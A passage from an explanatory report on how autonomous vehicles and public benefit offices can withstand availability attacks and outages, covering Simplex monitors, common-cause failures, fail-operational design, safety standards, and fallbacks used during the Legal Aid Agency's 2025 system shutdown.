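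In another simulator, the monitor sent the missed obstacle's position to the planner before resorting to the brakes, and the vehicle finished 29 of 39 runs. The published algorithm sets no time limit on replanning. A vehicle under a latency attack would need one, because the monitor could otherwise be waiting for the component that the attack had slowed.

### Forcing the switch

An attacker may want the monitor to switch to the fallback. TrackShield kept a tracker on time under attack, but the tracker lost nearly all the real objects. A monitor like the one Bansal and colleagues built would then detect obstacles all along the street that the learned model had missed, and would keep braking for them. An attacker can also exploit a strict timer. In the pendulum example, the slowest ordinary reply would have missed the deadline if it had taken 0.03 milliseconds longer.

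The damage from a forced switch to the simple controller depends on what that controller can do. If it can only brake, every switch interrupts the trip, but if it can follow the lane slowly, the passengers arrive late.

A larger recoverable region makes a switch harder to force. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that an overcautious estimate of the region restricts the complex controller. They give a mobile robot several simple controllers and calculate the safe region for its current situation as the robot runs. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and that the method also protected it from a controller trained by imitation.

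Other monitors calculate which states the system could reach next and switch only if one of them is unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes doing this within a fixed limit on computation. The limit matters because such calculations can be too demanding for a real-time system, as Nesti and colleagues warn, and because an attacker who could slow the monitor would have little need to attack the controller.

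### Redundancy and shared causes

Simplex fails if both controllers fail together, and so does any other design with a backup. Suppose each of two channels has a probability of 0.0001 of failing during a trip. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in a hundred million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other as well. The probability becomes

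0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005

which is about 500 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding more channels of the same kind hardly helps.

| Channels | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if 5% of failures affect every channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.00000001 | about 0.000005 |
| 3 | 0.000000000001 | about 0.000005 |

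Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would make the two-channel system about five times safer, a much larger gain than adding a third channel would bring.

An attacker looks for a shared cause because one attack can then disable both channels. The 5% describes how often accidental failures affect both channels, so it doesn't limit someone who targets both deliberately. If one trip in 100,000 were attacked and half of those attacks disabled both channels, attacks would add 0.000005 to the probability of losing both on a given trip, doubling the total.

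ISO uses the term "coupling factors" for features that link failures in separate components. Its examples include two computers in a compartment that floods and two chips on the same 3.3-volt supply. An attacker can also use a shared network, processor or satellite clock to make components fail together.

Engineers reduce coupling through separation and diversity. Separation means giving each channel its own power, wiring, computer and place in the vehicle. This adds expense and weight, and it runs against the trend towards one central computer. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that spreading a function over many components adds delays, which make the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) harder to meet, but that a central computer creates a single point of failure.

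Diversity means meeting the same requirement in different ways, for example by detecting obstacles with a camera and a neural network in one channel, and with lidar and geometry in the other. Identical copies, by contrast, can fail in the same way at the same time. Some safety chips run the same program on two identical cores, one slightly behind the other, and compare the results. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) explains that if a disturbance hits both cores at once, any errors it causes will differ, so the comparison will expose it. However, a crafted image gives both cores the same extra work, so they produce the same late answer and the comparison detects no error.

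An attacker probably needs two attacks when a system uses different sensors and algorithms, but ISO cautions that diversity doesn't guarantee independence. In the DetStorm simulations, lidar protected the vehicle from a projected pattern in clear weather but failed in rain, so an attacker could have waited for rain.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

After a failure, a fail-safe system goes to a safe state, while a fail-operational system continues to perform its function. Train air brakes are fail-safe because they stay off only while there is enough pressure in the brake pipe, so a burst pipe stops the train. Stopping is safe largely because the signals keep the next train out of that section of track. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its essential flight controls have to be fail-operational.

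A car that loses a function can stop, but the traffic behind may hit it. How much the car must keep doing depends partly on whether someone can take over, so Becker and colleagues match their fail-safe and fail-operational designs to levels of automation. A lane-keeping system can sound a warning and switch off if the driver is attentive, but a driverless vehicle has to keep steering, at least for a while. Many designs allow reduced performance, such as a lower speed, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) calls fail-degraded.

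Fail-operational design is expensive. According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, it typically needs independent hardware to combine high integrity with high availability. It also needs a way to choose between the hardware channels. In the driving system that *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) analyses, this arbitration logic must select the right channel and complete the switch within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). It must also meet the strictest of ISO 26262's four integrity levels, which is sensible because an error in the logic could disconnect two working channels.

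### Where should a vehicle stop?

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state, but the risk depends on where the vehicle stops. In a live lane, other drivers may run into it, as reportedly happened in Wuhan. In a tunnel, passengers have few ways out if there is a fire, and the vehicle may block rescuers. On an ambulance route, it may delay help for a patient elsewhere, even if its passengers are safe.

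ISO 26262 allows for a period of emergency operation, in which the vehicle stays safe after a fault until it can reach a safe state. Developers have to set a maximum length for this period. The table gives approximate times for a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h that keeps that speed as long as it can and brakes at 4 m/s².

| Stopping place | Time needed | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 3.5 seconds | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane |
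| A lay-by 200 metres ahead | 16 seconds | Also the detection of other traffic and the edge of the road |
| Just beyond a tunnel with 2 kilometres left | 2.5 minutes | Also positioning without satellites |

A vehicle that can only brake has to stop roughly where it is. To reach a better place, it needs a fail-operational fallback, even if the fallback's only task is to find somewhere to stop.

If the fallback fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during the longer, 2.5-minute journey is about 1 in 24,000, a risk that seems well worth accepting to get out of a tunnel. But an attacker who has disabled the main channel has 2.5 minutes instead of 3.5 seconds to disable the fallback. A vehicle can avoid part of this problem by checking both channels before it enters a tunnel and taking another route if one has failed.

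A company also has to plan for many of its vehicles stopping at once, because no single vehicle's hazard analysis will reveal that danger.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics. Its third part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), requires developers to define the system, analyse its hazards and write a functional safety concept. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough for the situation. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applied this approach to an automated highway system.

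ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and calls for a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use.

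| Standard | Version | What it requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Hazard analysis, safety goals, and control of a fault within the FTTI | The length of the FTTI, the safe state and the design |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | A search for situations the function handles badly, and steps to reduce the risk | Which situations to test, and how much remaining risk to accept |
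| ISO/SAE 21434 | First edition, 2021 | Threat analysis and risk treatment throughout the vehicle's life | The choice of defences |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since 2021 | A certified cybersecurity management system, and protection against listed threats, including denial of service | The technical solution, which the approval authority assesses |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case for driving without human supervision | The argument, the evidence and any hazards missing from its lists |

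None of these standards sets a deadline for perception, a minimum number of channels or a list of acceptable stopping places. It is hard to avoid leaving these choices open in standards that apply to many kinds of vehicle, but compliance is therefore weak evidence that a particular vehicle would withstand an availability attack. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its own requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and states that design teams are expected to extend its lists.

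A new edition of ISO 26262 is in development. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was still a working draft in March 2026, and the consultancy Omnex expects publication in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). In the United States, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discusses functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality and UL 4600 as ways to reduce risk during development.

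ISO 26262 covers harm to people, so a vehicle that stops safely has met its goal, however often it stops. ISO/SAE 21434 also covers the loss of a vehicle's function when nobody gets hurt, so it fits many availability attacks better.

An attack that only changes a vehicle's surroundings could be missed by both safety and security standards. When two boxes beside a lane make a vehicle stop permanently, no component has malfunctioned, and nobody has broken into a computer. ISO 21448 would cover the boxes if they were there by accident, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A developer could therefore treat the case as a rare coincidence and give it low priority, although anyone with two boxes can cause it deliberately.

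## How should a public service decide while its system is down?

A vehicle that loses a function can usually stop somewhere and leave its passengers late but safe, but a public body has no equivalent safe option. If nobody decides on an application for food assistance, the applicant goes as hungry as if the office had refused the application. Delay can also keep a prisoner in a cell past his release date, or keep a voter off the register until the election is over.

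Suspending decisions during an outage is fairly safe only when those decisions take something away. If the software that cuts benefits or orders evictions goes down, most of the people affected are better off until it returns. Child protection is an exception, since waiting may leave a child in danger. Decisions that grant something are harder to suspend safely. The table sorts some of them by rough judgements of how fast delay does harm and whether a later decision can undo the harm.

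| Decision | When delay starts to do harm | Can a later decision undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Release from detention | Within hours | No |
| Emergency food or shelter | Within a day or two | No |
| Adding a voter to the register | When the registration deadline passes | No |
| Regular benefit payment | Within days for people without savings | Partly, since back pay doesn't reverse an eviction |
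| Business licence | Within weeks | Partly, since the lost sales are gone |
| Tax refund | Within months for most people | Mostly, with interest |

A public service could easily rank voter registration wrongly, because a week's delay does the voter no harm for most of the year but makes them miss the election if it begins on the last day to register.

### Recovery time and recovery point

A continuity plan sets out how an organisation will keep its essential work going during a disruption. The main US guide for government computer systems is NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, by Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010). Planning starts with a business impact analysis, in which the organisation lists its processes, the resources each one needs, and its maximum tolerable downtime, which is how long each process can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. Planners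 use this limit to set two targets for the computer system.

The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest the system may stay down. It has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff need time to catch up after the system returns:

RTO ≤ maximum tolerable downtime − time to catch up

If applicants for emergency food can wait at most five days, and the office needs two days to enter and decide the claims that arrived during the outage, the system has to be back within three days.

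The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most recent work, measured in time, that an organisation is willing to lose when it restores its data. An office that copies its records every midnight and loses them at 6 pm loses 18 hours of applications. Those applicants would have to apply again, and many wouldn't know it. To meet an RPO of one hour, the office would have to copy its records at least hourly.

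The RPO and RTO were designed for accidents, where the last working state is safe to restore. After an attack, that state may not be safe. If the intruders have been inside for months, as in Nevada, the previous night's backup may contain their way in. The newest clean copy may therefore be far older than the RPO allows, and the time spent finding it counts against the RTO.

### Six months without a legal aid system

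The Legal Aid Agency decides who gets publicly funded lawyers in England and Wales, and pays those lawyers. It detected an attack on its systems in April 2025, took its main system for civil cases offline on 16 May and reopened it to all users on 1 December. The case is unusually useful because the agency published details of several of its fallbacks.

In *Legal Aid Agency* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the justice minister Sarah Sackman admitted that no disaster recovery plan for the digital systems had existed before the attack. She added that even a fully funded plan would only have restored the systems with the same weaknesses that let the attackers in. That is a fair point about instant restoration, but a plan could also have covered rebuilding a clean system, so it is a poor excuse for not having one.

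The agency had continuity plans for its essential services. According to Sackman, staff had tested them, and they worked well enough at first to give the agency time to design longer-term measures, which it introduced in June. She thinks the response maintained access to justice without adding to court backlogs. However, Solicitor News' *Legal Aid Agency pulls back emergency measures months after cyber attack* describes lawyers' complaints about delays and financial strain on firms.

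Official figures may not settle the disagreement, because some of them will exclude the outage. The Legal Aid Agency's *Director of Legal Aid Casework Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026) says that where system data are missing, the agency will calculate the year's performance from only the months with reliable data.

### Five fallbacks

While its system is down, an office can have staff decide cases by hand, use simpler rules, approve claims provisionally, extend deadlines, or keep paying people what it paid them before.

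| Fallback | Likely errors | Main opening for fraud | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or manual processing | Slips in arithmetic and copying, and different answers from different staff | The same claim at two offices that can't see each other's records | Rhode Island's benefits, Nevada's welfare offices |
| Simpler rules | Wrong answers in unusual cases | Claims written to fit a known threshold | Legal aid without means-based contributions |
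| Provisional approval, checked later | Payments to people who turn out not to qualify | False claims from people who disappear before the check | Emergency legal aid |
| Extended deadlines | Few, though evidence gets older | Little | Late bills from legal aid lawyers |
| Payment at the last known rate | Amounts that no longer fit the person's circumstances | Failure to report a new job or a death | Average weekly payments to legal aid lawyers |

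**Manual processing** is the most flexible of these options, but also the slowest, as the delays in Rhode Island showed. It suits the few decisions that need judgement and can't wait, such as a release from detention.

**Simpler rules** can handle far more cases. For example, an office might replace a scoring model with a short checklist, run on a separate computer, that approves anyone whose last recorded income was below a fixed amount. The Legal Aid Agency made a more modest change by removing a calculation. Clients with enough income or savings normally pay a contribution towards their legal costs. The agency's annual report explains that amended regulations removed those contributions from 27 June 2025 for everyone who qualified financially. This saved work, with the known drawback that some people who could have paid did not.

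**Provisional approval** is worth the risk when the expected harm of making honest people wait exceeds the expected loss from paying the others. If p is the share of claims that would fail a full check, H the harm to an eligible person of waiting, and C the loss from paying an ineligible one, then the office should approve when

(1 − p) × H > p × C

Measuring hunger in pounds is crude, but it shows how much the decision depends on the share of applicants who are ineligible. If that share is 10% and a wrong payment loses £400, approval makes sense when waiting would do an eligible applicant more than about £44 of harm. If the share is 50%, the harm has to exceed £400. An office can't assume that the share will stay at its usual level, because more people will make false claims once they hear that nobody is checking. It can limit its losses by making the first payment small. With half of applicants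 ineligible, a £100 payment would lower the threshold from £400 to £100.

The agency let lawyers grant emergency representation themselves. Such a grant normally lasts eight weeks, and a client who later fails the full financial assessment may have to repay the cost. The agency greatly extended that period during the outage, which could have made the bill much larger. The amended regulations therefore provided that clients who failed the assessment would lose their legal aid from then on but would not have to repay past costs. *Legal Aid Agency data breach*, by the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, lists a similar assurance for lawyers that the agency won't take back payments if it disagrees with how a firm used its delegated powers.

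Without these promises, the fallback might have failed because lawyers who feared having to return the money would have turned away doubtful cases. But the promises also make the later check much weaker, and the lawyers who approve cases earn money from those cases. The agency at least knew who the lawyers were, because they held contracts with it. A benefits office that approved claims from strangers would take a larger risk.

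The new regulations took effect six weeks after the shutdown. An office whose continuity plan depends on provisional approval should therefore obtain the legal power to grant it in advance. Otherwise, its staff may be ready to approve claims but not allowed to.

**Extended deadlines** protect people from losing a right because a website was down. The Legal Aid Agency's *Contingency Recoupments* (2025), a guide for lawyers, sets no time limit for bills that built up during the outage and promises no penalties for lateness. Extensions cost little and are very hard to exploit, but they don't give anyone food or money, and they move work into the period when the office is busiest.

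**Payment at the last known rate** needs only a list of names and amounts. Its errors grow with time. If the correct amount changes for 2% of recipients each month, about 11% of payments are wrong after six months. New applicants aren't on the list, so they get nothing.

The agency paid its civil lawyers this way. A firm or barrister could claim a weekly payment equal to their average from February to April 2025, or ask for a different sum in an unusual week. The first payments went out on 4 June, nearly three weeks after the shutdown, and covered two weeks. Payments for civil representation from April to December 2025 came to £639 million, compared with £695 million of spending on closed claims in the same months of 2024, according to Resolution's *Legal aid statistics October* (2026). The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the scheme maintained most of the usual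 payments.

It also left the lawyers with debts, because the payments were advances on bills they would submit later. The agency recovers the money at about a quarter of the rate at which it was paid out. In the guide's example, a firm that received £10,000 a week for 34 weeks owes £340,000 and repays £2,500 a week for 136 weeks, from February 2026 into September 2028. To keep its usual income, the firm has to submit bills at 125% of its normal rate until the debt is repaid.

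The formula sets the weekly repayment by dividing the debt by four times the number of payments, whatever period each payment covered. In another of the guide's examples, a firm waits until week 25 and then claims £538,976 for all its work so far. That counts as one payment, so the firm has to repay the whole sum in four weeks, at £134,744 a week. The firm could ask for a pause, but a rehearsal with a few invented firms would have revealed this sort of result before anyone depended on the scheme.

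A sensible plan would combine the fallbacks. The office could keep paying existing recipients, make small provisional payments to new applicants in urgent need, reserve manual work for decisions about liberty and safety, and extend the deadline for everyone else.

### A ten-day outage and a hundred-day queue

Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a day and can decide 11,000. Its system goes down for 10 days, and it has no fallback. The backlog is then

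10 × 10,000 = 100,000

When the system returns, the office still receives 10,000 new cases a day, so it has only 1,000 decisions a day to spare for old ones. Clearing the backlog takes

100,000 / (11,000 − 10,000) = 100 days

The service isn't back to normal until day 110, even if the office met its recovery time objective on day 10. If staff take cases in order, someone who applies on the day the system returns waits about nine days. The outage delays about 1.1 million cases, a million of which arrive after the repair. About nine tenths of the total waiting happens after the repair, because the queue takes ten times as long to clear as it took to build.

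Small changes in the office's spare capacity matter a great deal.

| Change to the example | Work waiting when the system returns | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 cases | 100 |
| Staff decide 4,000 cases a day by hand during the outage | 60,000 cases | 60 |
| The same, but entering each paper decision later takes a quarter of the work of a normal case | Equivalent to 70,000 cases | 70 |
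| Overtime raises capacity to 12,000 a day after the outage | 100,000 cases | 50 |
| Worried people apply twice, so 10,500 cases a day arrive after the outage | 100,000 cases | 200 |

The table omits provisional approval because it hardly shortens the queue. The office still has to check all 100,000 cases, but applicants have money while they wait.

Taking urgent cases first shortens their wait a lot and delays the others only a little. If a tenth of all cases are urgent, 10,000 of them are waiting when the system returns and another 1,000 arrive each day. The office can clear the urgent ones in a single day, though the whole backlog still takes 100 days.

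An attacker could exploit the slow recovery. In the example, a 10-day outage every 110 days would keep the office from ever quite catching up, even though its system worked 91% of the time. If the outages came more often, the backlog would grow without limit.

In a letter to lawyers, the Legal Aid Agency (2025) said its June measures were partly meant to prevent "an unsustainable backlog of cases". According to the annual report, by July 2026 the agency had processed 99% of the bills for routine advice work that had built up while its systems were offline.

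### Skills and records that the office no longer has

A manual fallback works only if staff can still do the job by hand. When software decides the ordinary cases, caseworkers see only the doubtful ones, and some may never have worked out an entitlement from the beginning. If 15% of an office's staff leave each year, only about 44% of those who knew the old procedure are still there after five years. The written instructions may also be out of date if the office updated only the software when the law changed.

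The office can depend on its system for records in ways nobody planned. Caseworkers can't pay people at the last known rate if the only list of rates is in the database. They may not have applicants' telephone numbers either, and the continuity plan could be stored on the network that is down. An offline copy of the essential records solves most of this, but it has to be recent enough to be useful, and it could also be stolen.

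Exercises can reveal these gaps. In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an imagined outage, which is cheap and good at exposing confusion about who may decide what. It doesn't measure whether staff can do the work. For that, the office needs a functional exercise. It might give ten caseworkers 200 closed cases on paper, disconnect their computers for a day, and compare their decisions with the original ones. If they finish 80 and disagree with the original decision in 12, the office knows that each person can handle about eight cases a day and that about 15% of the answers will differ. (Some of the original decisions may have been the wrong ones.)

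A one-day exercise is little guide to how a plan will work six months into an outage. The legal aid plans had passed their tests, but Sackman names the need for longer-term options as one of the lessons of the attack. Planners could at least calculate how large the errors in last-known payments, the lawyers' debts and the backlog would become over several months, since all three grow with time.

### What the law requires

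The EU's AI Act sets specific requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in migration and in access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so software that assesses benefit claims can fall under the requirements. Article 15 requires such a system to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. A developer may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require a backup plan.

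These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as essential services and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
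| Older systems intended for public authorities, even without a major redesign | 2 August 2030 |

An authority that starts using a benefits model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore run it without having to comply with Article 15 until August 2030.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers any system that processes personal data, whether or not it contains a learned model. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Where appropriate, this includes the ability to keep processing systems available and resilient and to restore access to personal data "in a timely manner" after an incident, along with regular testing of the security measures. The article doesn't specify a number of hours. It concerns data and the systems that process them, so an office might restore every file promptly and still have nobody able to decide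 a claim.

Canada has a duty aimed more directly at automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires strategies, plans or measures to support IT and business continuity, depending on how much a system could affect people. Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary, describes these as contingency plans and backup systems for when the decision system becomes unavailable. The directive also requires training so that employees can review, explain and oversee the system. This training is useful, but an employee who is good at checking a model's decisions can still be slow at making them without it.
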